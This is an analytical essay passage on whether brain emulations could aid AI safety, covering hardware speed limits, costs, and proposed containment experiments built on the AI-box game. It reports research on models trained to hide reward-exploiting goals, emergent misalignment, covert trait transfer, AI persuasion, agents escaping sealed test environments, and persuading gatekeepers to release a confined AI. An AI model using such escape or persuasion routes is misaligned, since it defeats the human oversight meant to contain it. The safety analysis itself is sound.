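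Part of the theory applies to AI more directly than to people. Many short-lived copies of a language model already run from the same saved state, and each starts without the others' experiences. An AI system may also not fear deletion, so its copies might sacrifice themselves for a shared goal more readily than people would. Experiments on emulated people could therefore lead researchers to underestimate how cooperative AI copies are.

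AI copies may also influence one another in ways that people can't. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues prompted a language model to favour owls and had it write lists containing only numbers. A second model trained on those lists named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models. It arises in training and not in conversation, so it isn't the kind of secret message that Shulman's inspectors might send, but studying human twins or emulated people would not have revealed it.

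### Questions that require an AI system

An emulated adult starts with values already formed. Tests can show what happens to those values afterwards, but not how a training process would have produced them. Many worries about AI concern that process, because developers reward a system for results they like, and the system may learn a different goal that earned the same reward.

Researchers can study the effects of bad training directly by training a model badly on purpose. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it recommended violence or wrote that AI should enslave humans. Studying people probably wouldn't have led anyone to predict this result, though psychologists might explain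 it afterward as bad habits spreading.

Researchers can also plant a goal in an AI model and see whether others can find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. They then asked four teams who didn't know the goal to investigate. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. The experiment works because the researchers know the right answer. Nobody knows an emulated person's true goals with the same certainty, so a team's findings about them couldn't be checked in the same way.

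Tests on an emulated person would show little about how a much more capable AI system would use options that people don't know exist. Such a system might find plans that no person would think of or be able to check, while an emulated person still has human ideas, even when running fast or working as a thousand copies. Running the emulation at higher speed would give supervisors some practice with a subject who thinks faster than they do, and containment tests could use the same set-up.

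Experiments on existing AI models face a similar problem, because future models will be more capable and may be trained differently. But researchers can compare several generations of models and look for a trend, and existing models resemble future ones much more than a person does. Researchers can also already restart AI models, copy them and record all their internal activity, as they could with an emulated person, but at a tiny fraction of the cost. An emulation is therefore useful mainly for studying human minds, or for checking whether a general claim holds for a second kind of mind.

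### What an imperfect copy would do to the results

The argument so far assumes an accurate copy, but early emulations would probably have errors. Errors in simulating plasticity would be a particular problem for experiments on values. If they slowly changed the person's character, a researcher who had given the person power at the start could easily attribute the change to the power.

Some of the processes behind learning are slow. If an animal eats something new and feels sick a few hours later, it learns to avoid that taste. In 2015, Adaikkan and Rosenblum described two molecular changes in the cortex that seem to make this possible. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, and one lasts about three hours and the other about eight. Modellers who assume that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would miss both changes.

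The wiring may also be misleading. In a talk recorded in the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Barry Bentley reported that when two neurons in the worm *C. elegans* are active together, a synapse connects them in only about 1% of cases. The human brain, like the worm's, also uses chemicals that spread between cells, and some of them affect mood and motivation. An emulation that left them out might reason well but have the wrong motivations.

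Linssen and Koene propose to catch errors with a large battery of tests. They define fidelity as how closely the emulated person matches the original, from patterns of nerve impulses to memory, planning, language and personal recollections. The emulation should match the original's scores, not beat them, so an emulation of somebody with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. They consider a comprehensive battery necessary but not sufficient, and there is no agreement on which tests it should include or what counts as a pass.

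Linssen and Koene also point out that a perfect copy could fail some of the tests. Someone who wakes up as software has lost their body, and that alone may change their personality, desires and goals. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes a similar allowance. It requires an emulation to behave "truly as a human" over long periods, but accepts that it may behave like a human who is running as a program. Linssen and Koene suggest testing people straight after the upload, before their view of themselves has had time to change. This would reveal missing memories or skills, but not a fault in plasticity that takes months to appear.

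A control copy deals with part of the problem. Researchers start two copies from the same state, give one of them power and the other an ordinary job, and let both live for the same length of time. Let $T$ be the true effect of power, and let $E_1$ and $E_0$ be the changes that faulty plasticity causes in the powerful copy and in the control. The difference that researchers measure is

$$(T + E_1) - E_0 = T + (E_1 - E_0).$$

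If the fault affects both copies equally, it cancels out. But it may well affect the copy with new power more, because that copy has a lot to learn and faulty learning rules do more damage the more someone learns. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with several versions of the model, as Linssen and Koene recommend for checking technical choices such as the length of each time step. If every version gives the same result, a fault in just one of them is unlikely to explain it, though they might all leave out the same molecule.

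A frozen emulation has no plasticity, so it avoids the problem of faulty plasticity. Researchers could use it for tests that last a few minutes, such as some lie detection work, but not to study how values change.

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses whether an emulation would be human-like or merely "humanish", meaning it behaved like a person but worked differently inside. One participant expects experiments to settle this by checking whether the causes of the emulation's responses match those in a biological brain. He adds that experience with language models, which sometimes only appear to understand, may be essential for designing the tests. If he is right, researchers will need to use AI research to validate emulations before emulations can contribute to it.

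### Emulated people as specimens of human values

A more modest proposal is to study an emulated person as a working example of human values. The Foresight Institute hopes emulation could advance the understanding of human nature in a way that makes alignment possible. Researchers could put one moral dilemma to the same person in a hundred wordings, without one answer influencing the next. They could weaken a single drive, such as the desire for approval, and see which judgements changed. They could also let the person think about a question for years and see what conclusion the person reached.

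Sceptics who expect emulation to arrive after AGI doubt that researchers need an emulated person to study human values. Language models have already learned a great deal about those values from human writing, and researchers can question living people instead of scanning the brains of dead ones. If neuroscientists discover how the brain produces its values, they will probably do so long before anyone completes an emulation. Because people disagree about values, researchers would also have to scan many of them to get a representative picture.

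The variance formula supports the sceptic on interviews. Living people can't forget a question, but researchers can give each wording to a different group. If a single answer has a total variance of $B + W = 1$, the difference between the average answers of two groups of 1,000 people has a variance of $2/1000$. That is accurate enough for most purposes, and a survey this size costs very little. Language models are a weaker substitute, because a model can describe people's values without acting on them, though that may not matter much if the aim is only to find out what people think.

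Models trained on human data fall between a general language model and an emulation. Park and colleagues interviewed each participant for two hours and gave the transcript to a language model, which answered a survey as that person. Its answers matched the participants' about 85% as well as the participants matched their own when they repeated the survey. In 2025, Binz and colleagues trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than nearly all of the specialised models that psychologists had built. But critics reported that it could repeat a list of 256 digits, whereas people manage about seven. Centaur had learned which choices people make without acquiring the limits that partly explain them.

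Recordings of brain activity might make such models more faithful. Mineault and colleagues review several ways to use them. One is to adjust an AI system until its internal representations resemble those in human brains, which might help it interpret instructions as intended and handle unfamiliar situations. Another is to infer the brain's goals from behaviour and brain data, and build similar goals into AI. A third is an "embodied digital twin", a network that learns to predict an animal's brain activity and behaviour and then controls a virtual body. They think detailed physical simulation of the human brain is probably many years away and would use computing power very inefficiently.

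These models are cheaper than an emulation but harder to trust in situations unlike their training, as participants in the uploading dialogue warned. Mineault and colleagues note that copying a brain's physical structure carries a related risk, since the copy may act in unintended ways if some details are wrong or if it has different experiences from the original, just as identical twins can lead very different lives.

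Emulation's clearest advantages over interviews and trained models would be that researchers could follow one person's reflection over many years and change particular parts of a brain to see which values depend on them. An AI developer might badly want to know what people would conclude after a century of careful thought. But an emulation is hardest to validate for this use, because no biological person has ever thought for a century, and a small error in simulating plasticity could grow over that time.

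## How much time faster emulations would gain

A century of careful thought is practical only if the emulated person thinks much faster than a biological one, and supporters of emulation often assume that emulations would run hundreds or thousands of times faster. Salamon uses the example of the nuclear arms race, in which the United States was four years ahead of the next country to build a bomb. If a team had the same lead in AI and ran emulated researchers 1,000 times faster than biological ones, they would have 4,000 years of subjective time to design safety measures before the team's rivals caught up.

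The time gained depends as much on the length of the lead as on the speed of the emulations. A team six months ahead gains 500 years of subjective time at a speed-up of 1,000, but only two and a half years at a speed-up of 5. Espionage can shorten a lead, as Soviet spies shortened the American lead on the atomic bomb. A rival that stole the emulation software and had enough chips could end the team's lead at once.

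Computers would also seem slower to a fast mind, so Salamon expects emulated researchers to keep up with AI programs and to prefer theory to brute force. At a speed-up of 1,000, a program that takes a thousand actions a second would seem to take one action a second, and a three-month AI training run would seem to last 250 years. But safety researchers also learn from experiments, which would seem just as slow to them.

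### Why all the chips must keep in step

In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the sceptic who expects emulations to arrive after AGI also estimates that emulated people would run at roughly human speed, and at most about five times that.

A simulator divides biological time into short steps, typically 0.1 milliseconds long. In each step, every chip updates its own neurons, sends the other chips a list of those that fired, and adds the effects of incoming impulses to the neurons that receive them. No chip can run ahead of the others, because a neuron on another chip may have just sent it an impulse. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) explains that a chip can safely work alone only for as long as the shortest synaptic delay in the model. In the circuit simulated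 in the paper, that delay is also 0.1 milliseconds, so the chips have to exchange impulses at every step.

To run at a speed-up of $s$, the machine must finish each step in $100/s$ microseconds. The sceptic assumes 20,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. Each chip then holds about 4.3 million neurons. Updating one neuron takes about 345 arithmetic operations, and a chip can do about $1.3\times10^{14}$ operations of this kind a second, so the updates take

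$$\frac{4.3\times10^{6}\times 345}{1.3\times10^{14}\ \text{per second}} \approx 11\ \text{microseconds}.$$

| Speed-up | Clock time for each step | Time left after updating the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | None |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | None, and one message across the network and back takes about this long |

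At a speed-up of 5, the chips have 9 microseconds to exchange impulses and process the synapses, and at 10 they don't even have time to finish updating the neurons.

Adding chips would help a little, because each would hold fewer neurons. If everything except the neuron updates still took 9 microseconds, $N$ chips would allow a speed-up of

$$s = \frac{100}{9 + 11\times\frac{20{,}000}{N}}.$$

With 200,000 chips this gives a speed of 9.9, so ten times the hardware only doubles it. Adding more chips could never raise the speed above 11, and in practice more chips would probably take longer to communicate.

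*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), a review of brain simulation hardware, finds a similar limit for a different reason. A graphics chip needs at least 2.5 microseconds to start each batch of work, and one leading simulation program starts four batches per step, which takes at least 10 microseconds. This delay alone limits the speed-up to about 10 times.

The sceptic may be slightly too pessimistic in assuming that every chip must wait for every other chip at each step. Signals between distant parts of a real brain take several milliseconds, so chips that simulate distant regions could exchange impulses less often. The same 20,000 chips might then get closer to a speed-up of 9, the limit set by the time needed to update the neurons. However, no simulation at this scale has come near human speed. A simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics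 chips ran at about 1/120 of real time, so a speed-up of 5 would require running about 600 times faster, with more detailed neurons.

### What an emulated researcher would cost

An emulation needs so many chips mainly because of memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and the program has to store the state of each one. The sceptic estimates that this takes 1 to 3.5 petabytes, depending on how many weak synapses the model can leave out. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with a central estimate of 20,000.

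The sceptic also assumes that the program updates a synapse only when an impulse arrives, rather than 10,000 times a second. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so this cuts the total computation about 25-fold. Without this shortcut, one emulation would need 400,000 to a million chips. Published tests of the method cover only networks small enough for a single chip, and nobody has checked that a detailed brain model still works without its weak synapses. The true number of chips could therefore be several times higher than 20,000.

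At \$2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost \$40,000 an hour. An emulation running at five times human speed would then cost \$8,000 per subjective hour, still 40 times the \$200 that the sceptic allows for a senior professional. Running it more slowly would save little, since the program needs the same memory at any speed. Keeping one emulated researcher running at five times human speed throughout a four-year lead would cost \$1.4 billion and produce 20 years of one person's thought.

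Few emulated people could run at once with these computing requirements. The sceptic uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2026, and 1% of those would run 20 emulated people. A company that gave 100,000 chips to emulation would gain five emulated researchers, who would do the work of at most 25 human researchers, and it would have fewer chips left for experiments.

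### Whether brain-like hardware raises the ceiling

Engineers who build hardware for brain simulation compete to simulate a standard circuit of about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, which represents the tissue under one square millimetre of the cortex's surface. The table shows some of the results that Senk, Schöfmann and their colleagues have collected.

| Year | Hardware | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
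| 2018 | SpiNNaker, a brain-like machine made of many small processors | 0.05 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, with better software | 1 |
| 2022 | Two computers with ordinary processors | 1.9 |
| 2023 | One graphics chip | 3.7 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, a cluster of 35 reconfigurable chips | 20 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore AI chips | 22.7 |

Schöfmann and colleagues hold the speed record for simulating the full standard circuit. Their Graphcore chips keep a small fast memory beside each processing core, so the cores spend less time waiting for data, and they simulate a day of biological time in about an hour. An analogue system called BrainScaleS gives each neuron its own electronic circuit and runs 10,000 times faster than biology, but only a reduced version of the standard circuit fits on it.

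These machines easily exceed a speed-up of 5, but only for a tiny piece of brain. A human brain has about 570,000 times as many synapses as the standard circuit. If memory needs grow in proportion, holding a whole brain would take over two million Graphcore chips. BrainScaleS-2, the newer analogue system, stores 131,072 synapses per chip, so it would need about 1.3 billion chips.

Larger machines also tend to be slower. When Schöfmann and colleagues used eight chips instead of four, the speed-up fell from 22.7 to 15.6 at best, because the impulses had further to travel. They attribute this partly to the small circuit needing so little computing, and think bigger models might make better use of extra chips. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019), which describes the SpiNNaker result, also expresses optimism that real-time simulation can continue as networks grow. But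 real time is a speed-up of only 1, and the standard circuit uses very simple neurons with no long-term plasticity.

Senk and colleagues think purpose-built machines could plausibly reach a speed-up of 100 on the standard circuit by using smaller transistors. They are much less hopeful about larger models. A model of 32 areas of the macaque visual system still runs far slower than real time, and adding plasticity would require more computation.

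Physics doesn't seem to rule out a speed-up of 1,000 for a whole brain, but the machine would need a lot of power. The Graphcore machine uses about 13 nanojoules each time an impulse reaches a synapse. If each of 170 trillion synapses receives one impulse a second, a human emulation would use about 2.2 megawatts at human speed. At a speed-up of 1,000 it would use 2.2 gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. The circuits for closely connected neurons would also have to sit close together, because a delay of 0.1 milliseconds in the brain would shrink to 0.1 microseconds in the machine, and light travels only 30 metres in that time.

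The ceiling near 5 therefore applies to clusters of existing AI chips. Better hardware could raise it, but companies have little reason to design that hardware and manufacture it in enormous quantities before a human emulation exists, so the first emulated people would probably have to run on chips that were already available.

### Research that waits for the physical world

Even a very fast researcher has to wait for some things. The essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* illustrates this with a room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*, in which a year passes for every day outside. If Google sent its Android programmers into the room, they would come out the next day with a year's worth of new code. But the company would still have to test the code under real conditions, review it and send it to customers at ordinary speed.

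Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a share $p$ of the work speeds up by a factor $s$ and the rest doesn't speed up at all, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+\dfrac{p}{s}}.$$

| Share of the work that speeds up | $s = 5$ | $s = 100$ | $s = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 50 | 91 |

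If 70% of the work is thinking and 30% is waiting for experiments, a speed-up of 1,000 makes the research only 3.3 times faster. During Salamon's four-year lead, the team would make about 13 years of ordinary progress, despite having 4,000 years to think. At a speed-up of 5, it would make about nine years of progress. The dispute over hardware therefore matters much less than it seems, unless nearly all the work is thinking.

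Much of today's safety research consists of training and testing AI models, which takes an emulated researcher as long as anyone else. Mathematical work on how to design a safe AI might be 99% thought, so a 1,000-fold speed-up would help far more there than a 5-fold one. Salamon's argument for speed is therefore strongest if theory can solve most of the safety problem. But researchers usually need experiments to tell whether a theory about AI is right, and a team that thought for centuries between experiments could build a great deal on an early mistake.

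Emulated people could avoid some of the waiting. Unlike the people in the cartoon's sealed room, they could send messages out, order equipment and switch to an independent project until a result arrived. Switching doesn't help when a researcher needs one result to decide what to try next. Senk and colleagues give this as a reason why neuroscientists can't simply run many slow simulations side by side.

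### Whether the extra time would favour safety

The 2011 workshop's advice against speeding up emulation led to an online debate about who would benefit from the extra time. One participant thought people without emulations had at most 150 years to solve the safety problem, and more likely 50 to 80, whereas emulated researchers could spend thousands of subjective years on it. But the participant also pointed out that emulation would speed up the developers of dangerous AI.

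A simple model makes the objection precise. Let $g$ be the yearly chance that safety researchers solve the problem and $d$ the yearly chance that somebody builds dangerous AI first. If emulation multiplies these rates by $e_g$ and $e_d$, the chance that safety comes first is

$$\frac{g\,e_g}{g\,e_g + d\,e_d}.$$

Suppose $g = 1\%$ and $d = 4\%$, which are invented numbers. Without emulation, safety comes first 20% of the time. If emulation speeds up both groups equally, the chance is still 20%, but the race ends sooner. If only the safety researchers have emulations and their work becomes 3.3 times faster, the chance rises to 45%. A speed-up of 5 would make their work 2.3 times faster and raise the chance to 36%.

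Emulation could also change the odds that safety comes first when both groups have it, because one kind of work may depend more on the physical world. Suppose safety research is 90% thought, while building dangerous AI is 50% thought and 50% waiting for training runs. At a speed-up of 1,000, safety then comes first 55% of the time. If the two shares are reversed, it comes first only 5% of the time. Salamon expects fast minds to favour theory, which suggests the first case. But a theorist with a thousand years to think might also find, with very few experiments, an algorithm that makes dangerous AI possible on a modest computer.

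Another participant replied that a group which controlled emulation would not need to hurry to build AGI, and that the race to emulation would be fairer than the race to AGI. Safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, so careful people need a large advantage to win the race to AGI, but they might need only a small one to win the race to emulation. The objector answered that such a group might hurry out of stupidity, and recommended developing enough safety theory beforehand to make waiting respectable.

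The reply is plausible for a group with no serious rivals and very low running costs. At the sceptic's prices, a group with 50 emulated researchers would spend about \$17.5 billion a year on chips. Whoever paid for them would want something in return, and the most valuable thing the group could offer might well be AGI. The group would also have to work without hurrying while its rivals caught up, and if emulation arrives after AGI, the rivals will already have AI of their own. Such a group could be this patient only if a government paid for it or a treaty held everyone else back.

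### Living at high speed

Four thousand years is about 50 human lifetimes, and nobody knows whether a human mind could stay sane or keep learning for that long. The essay on the cartoon's time chamber compares a year inside it to solitary life in a top-security prison. It also notes that people accept isolation on oil rigs and Antarctic bases if the pay or the science is good enough, but a stint on a rig lasts only weeks.

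Waiting for answers from outside would be a nuisance even at a speed-up of 5. If a colleague replied the next morning, 16 hours later, the emulated person would experience a wait of over three days. The emulated person could slow down to human speed for a conversation, but at the sceptic's prices an hour's meeting would cost \$40,000 and take up time in which they could have done five hours of work.

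The team might run ten researchers together at the same speed, since company would help. That would take 200,000 chips and cost \$400,000 an hour. But according to the essay, people are worse at criticising their own ideas than other people's, and a closed group can easily follow a wrong idea for a long time. At a speed-up of 1,000, an error that an outside reviewer would catch within a week could go uncorrected for 19 subjective years.

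A project could limit the strain by giving each emulated person a term of 20 subjective years and then starting a fresh copy, who would read the notes left by earlier copies. Filling 4,000 years would take 200 terms. If each new copy needed two years to catch up, the project would lose a tenth of its time, and the loss would grow as the notes accumulated. The plan assumes that the volunteers would accept being replaced and that the copies wouldn't all make the same mistakes.

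If hardware limits the speed-up to 5, the emulated researchers would gain much less time but would also be under much less strain. A four-year lead would become 20 subjective years, an ordinary length of time to spend in one career, and they could still keep up with the world by e-mail.

### Comparison with the AI assistants of 2026

AI models can already do some research work, such as writing code, summarising papers and drafting reports. The sceptic calculates that a 2,000-word memo from a leading model costs a few cents at 2026 prices, while an emulated person who needed four subjective hours to write it would cost \$32,000 at a speed-up of 5. The 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading model at once, or about 200 if future models need 100 chips each. The emulated person's memo might be better, but it would have to be several hundred thousand times more valuable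 to justify the price.

AI assistants also speed up research. If they did 70% of a rival team's work 20 times as fast, that team would work three times as fast overall. A team that relied on emulated people with a speed-up of 5 would work only 2.3 times as fast, and would lose its lead. If it used AI assistants too, most of its gain would come from them.

The best remaining use for a fast emulated person is to check what AI produces. According to the essay on the time chamber, as tools get faster, the person using them accounts for a larger share of the total time. If AI did everything in a safety project except the final checking, which only a trusted human could do, a checker who worked five times faster would make the whole project almost five times faster.

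But \$40,000 also pays 200 biological reviewers \$200 each for an hour's work. If they can divide the checking, they will do 40 times as much as one emulated person at a speed-up of 5. The emulated person has the advantage only when one trusted individual must make a long series of decisions, each depending on the one before. Questioning a confined AI may be such a task, because a team can't easily divide a conversation.

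## Testing containment with emulated prisoners and gatekeepers

Anyone who questions a confined AI gives it a chance to argue for its release. If the AI is much more intelligent than its questioner, it might succeed no matter how well engineers have sealed the computer. For a long time, the best-known evidence on this came from a game in which one person pretends to be the AI. An emulated person would be a better stand-in because they really would be software on a sealed computer. Emulated people could also play the questioner.

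### The AI-box experiment

Eliezer Yudkowsky began the AI-box experiment in 2002 to settle a recurring argument. Someone would propose keeping an AI on sealed hardware, with a single channel for talking to its programmers. Yudkowsky would answer that a smarter-than-human AI would persuade the programmers to let it out. The other person would reply that they could always say no, so Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself.

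The other player is the gatekeeper, who decides whether to let the AI out. The two type to each other in a private chat channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper can resolve beforehand to refuse whatever happens, and can refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking until the time is up. If the gatekeeper doesn't let the AI out, the AI player pays a small sum. This was \$10 in the first game, in March 2002, and \$20 in the second, that July.

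Those two games had only two agreed rules, the minimum time and secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol afterwards and says he had followed its rules for the AI player in both games. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper anything real, such as money after the game. A release counts only if the gatekeeper grants it knowingly and willingly, not if the AI player obtains it by a trick. The AI player also decides the results of any imagined test. For example, if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has supplied one, and the gatekeeper can't then declare that the cure killed the patients.

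The players may not reveal what they said to each other unless both agree. Yudkowsky made this rule so that sceptics couldn't read a transcript and decide that the arguments would never have worked on them. But the rule also prevents researchers from learning why a gatekeeper gave in, or whether the same conversation would have persuaded anyone else. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

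### Three releases in five games

Yudkowsky won both of the 2002 games. He later played three more, against people who promised him thousands of dollars if he succeeded, and won the first but lost the other two. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

Suppose every game had the same chance $p$ of ending in a release. The 95% interval for $p$ then runs from about 15% to 95%. Its lower end is the value at which three or more releases in five games would happen only 2.5% of the time:

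$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5 = 0.025, \qquad p \approx 0.147.$$

At the upper end, three or fewer releases would be equally unlikely. Five games are therefore too few to distinguish gatekeepers who usually hold out from those who almost never do.

Even this wide interval depends on the games being alike, and they weren't. In 2002, Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who wanted to confine AI in this way and who said they couldn't imagine it persuading them. His later opponents seemed to him merely curious, and they had far more money to lose. Both of the 2002 games ended in a release, but that would happen 30% of the time if the three releases fell at random among the five games, so it's only weak evidence that high stakes make gatekeepers firmer.

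People other than Yudkowsky have since won as the AI. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI, and another player's account is titled *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. These accounts don't help us estimate how often the AI wins, since people are more likely to write up a surprising game than a dull one.

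The game also differs from real confinement, and nobody knows whether escape is easier in the game or in reality. A real gatekeeper could end the conversation, consult colleagues and think for a week, and would have much more to lose than \$20. But a human with two hours is a poor substitute for a superhuman AI with months.

### What AI can already do by text

There is now much better evidence on how well AI changes people's minds, though none of it comes from gatekeepers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

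In one of the experiments, professional canvassers moved ratings about 7 points further than a chat on a neutral subject did, while the AI moved ratings by about 13 points. Half of these canvassers had held about 10,000 or more conversations in their careers. World-championship debaters also did worse than the AI, even after practising against the model that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said at key moments. No individual human persuader did better than the AI.

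The AI's advantage seems to have come from the quantity of information it supplied. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the coached debaters averaged 59 words and took 110 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds, it only tied with the coached debaters. Anyone who confines an AI could impose the same limits, but the gatekeeper would still face something as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

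*This House Debates AI* (2026) reports a more even contest between a language model and human experts. In Oxford-style debates, each judged by five independent raters, the model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. This fits the finding about quantity if the format limited how much each side could say, as formal debates usually do.

A rating is easy to change, so Hackenburg and colleagues also measured donations. They gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity raised it by less than 7 pence. Participants who refused kept the money, as a gatekeeper does, but £1 is little reason to resist.

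None of these participants had resolved to refuse. A gatekeeper whose willingness to release an AI starts at 5 on a scale of 100 and rises by 13 points would still refuse. Averages also conceal the few people who change their minds completely, and a prisoner needs only one of them. The effect on opinions had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied when Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later. That fading offers little protection here, because a gatekeeper who regrets the decision a month later has already released the AI.

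Researchers could close much of this gap without emulations by recruiting people who are sure they would refuse, paying them well for refusing, and letting an AI talk to them for hours instead of minutes. Such a study would give better evidence about containment than either the games or the persuasion experiments, and would cost a tiny fraction of what an emulated person would.

### An emulated prisoner

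Nobody seems to have proposed in any detail using emulated people to test a box, though several writers have suggested parts of the idea. Salamon wanted to restart emulated people to test them for jobs. *Matrioshka Testing*, a post on a question-and-answer site, comes closest. It proposes keeping an AI or an uploaded human in a simulated world for a million subjective years and deleting them if they misbehave, but this would test the prisoner's conduct rather than the strength of the box. The experiments below are therefore based on what the technology would permit, not on a published plan.

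The simplest experiment would use an emulated person as the prisoner and biological people as the gatekeepers. The prisoner would meet each gatekeeper in exactly the same state, with no memory of earlier gatekeepers, and the researchers would count how many gatekeepers released the prisoner. They could then repeat the experiment with the prisoner running faster.

Figures from Hackenburg and colleagues suggest how much a modest speed-up might help. At the coached debaters' pace, a 294-word message would take about nine minutes to write. An emulated debater running five times as fast, near the limit that the sceptic calculates for existing AI chips, could write it in 110 seconds, the time a biological debater took to write 59 words. To send it within a second, as the AI did, the emulation would have to run more than 500 times as fast as a biological debater. If people are persuaded by the quantity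 of information, the release rate should rise with the emulation's speed.

If an ordinary person, emulated at ordinary speed, got past trained gatekeepers in more than a few percent of attempts, that would be a reason to trust text-only boxes less. If the success rate rose steeply with speed, that would be a strong reason to limit how much a confined AI can write. If speed made no difference, the AI's advantage in the 2026 experiments probably came from something that faster writing doesn't provide.

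For the experiment to work, the gatekeepers would have to believe that a release was real, and the prisoner would have to want one. A volunteer who expects to be freed soon anyway may not try very hard to get out, but it may not be permissible to run the experiment on a prisoner without that assurance. The experiment would also test only whether the gatekeepers can be persuaded, and in 2026 AI agents got out of supposedly sealed test environments without persuading anyone to release them.

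### An emulated gatekeeper

Researchers could instead emulate the gatekeeper and restart the emulation after every attempt, so that the gatekeeper met each of a thousand attempts as if it were the first. They would measure what share of attempts ended in a release, and whether that share depended on the gatekeeper's mood, tiredness or training.

This would also remove the reason for Yudkowsky's secrecy rule. A sceptic who reads a transcript and says "I wouldn't have fallen for that" is making an untested prediction. If the sceptic were emulated too, researchers could test it by having the same prisoner, in the same state, try to persuade the sceptic. They could also rerun the original conversation from just before the gatekeeper gave in, with one message changed, to see whether the gatekeeper still gave in.

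If determined gatekeepers yielded to one approach in five, it would show that a determined person can't always say no. A gatekeeper's refusal of thousands of varied approaches from skilled opponents would be some evidence against the view that anybody can be talked into anything. As with other experiments on one emulated person, though, researchers would learn more about that person from more runs, but hardly anything about other people.

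Restarting helps an attacker as well. If each new approach has an independent chance $r$ of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ approaches works is

$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

If $r$ is only 1%, trying 300 approaches gives a 95% chance of finding one that works. Someone who stole the gatekeeper's saved state could run this search in private, then use only the successful conversation on the gatekeeper on duty. An emulated gatekeeper whose saved state might leak could therefore be less secure than a biological one.

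Regularly replacing the gatekeeper with a fresh copy, as Shulman suggests for trusted workers, would undo any slow persuasion by the prisoner. But it would erase the gatekeeper's memory of what the prisoner had already tried, while the prisoner would still remember. An experiment could compare gatekeepers who are replaced daily with gatekeepers who serve for a month.

Yudkowsky also suggested games in which the AI has to convince a whole committee, or a majority of it. Researchers could give some prisoners a committee of different people and others a committee of copies of one person. Copies share the same weaknesses, so each added copy probably provides less protection than a different person would. Comparing the release rates would show how much less.

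### Fast gatekeepers watching an AI

In the third experiment, the prisoner is an actual AI. To test Salamon's idea that fast emulated people could supervise such a system, researchers could plant a known number of forbidden actions in its work and have emulated gatekeepers running at different speeds look for them. They would record the number of actions caught, the false alarms, the time taken, and any cases where the AI persuaded gatekeepers to ignore a forbidden action they had found.

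Salamon's case for emulated supervisors would be stronger if gatekeepers caught far more at five times human speed than at human speed. If they caught no more, the difficulty would lie in understanding the AI's work, and extra time wouldn't help much. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) reports that Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and AI safety organisations, doubted that emulation was a practical way to keep up with AI. He remarked that little could have been done to help horses compete with cars.

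Much of this experiment is possible today because the important variable is the AI's speed relative to the person watching it. Slowing the AI to a fifth of its speed gives an ordinary person as much time per action as a fivefold speed-up of the gatekeeper would. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar when they delayed the AI's messages. Emulated gatekeepers would be worth having only if slowing the AI cost even more than running them, or if the AI had to act too quickly for any biological person to intervene.

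### Why an escape is stronger evidence than a failure

Let $r_H$ be the rate at which a certain gatekeeper releases a human-level prisoner, and $r_A$ the rate at which the same gatekeeper would release a more capable AI. If the AI is at least as good at getting out, then

$$r_A \geq r_H.$$

If the experiment shows that $r_H$ is at least 20%, then $r_A$ is at least 20% too, and the box can't safely hold the AI. If the experiment instead shows that $r_H$ is below 1%, the inequality allows $r_A$ to be anything from 0% to 100%.

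A secure result should therefore change people's minds very little. Imagine someone who thinks it equally likely that a box would or wouldn't hold a superhuman AI. They also think that if it wouldn't, a human-level prisoner would have a 10% chance of getting out during the experiment, and that if it would, the prisoner would have none. When nobody gets out, their confidence in the box should rise from 50% to

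$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5\times 0.9} \approx 53\%.$$

An escape would reduce it to zero.

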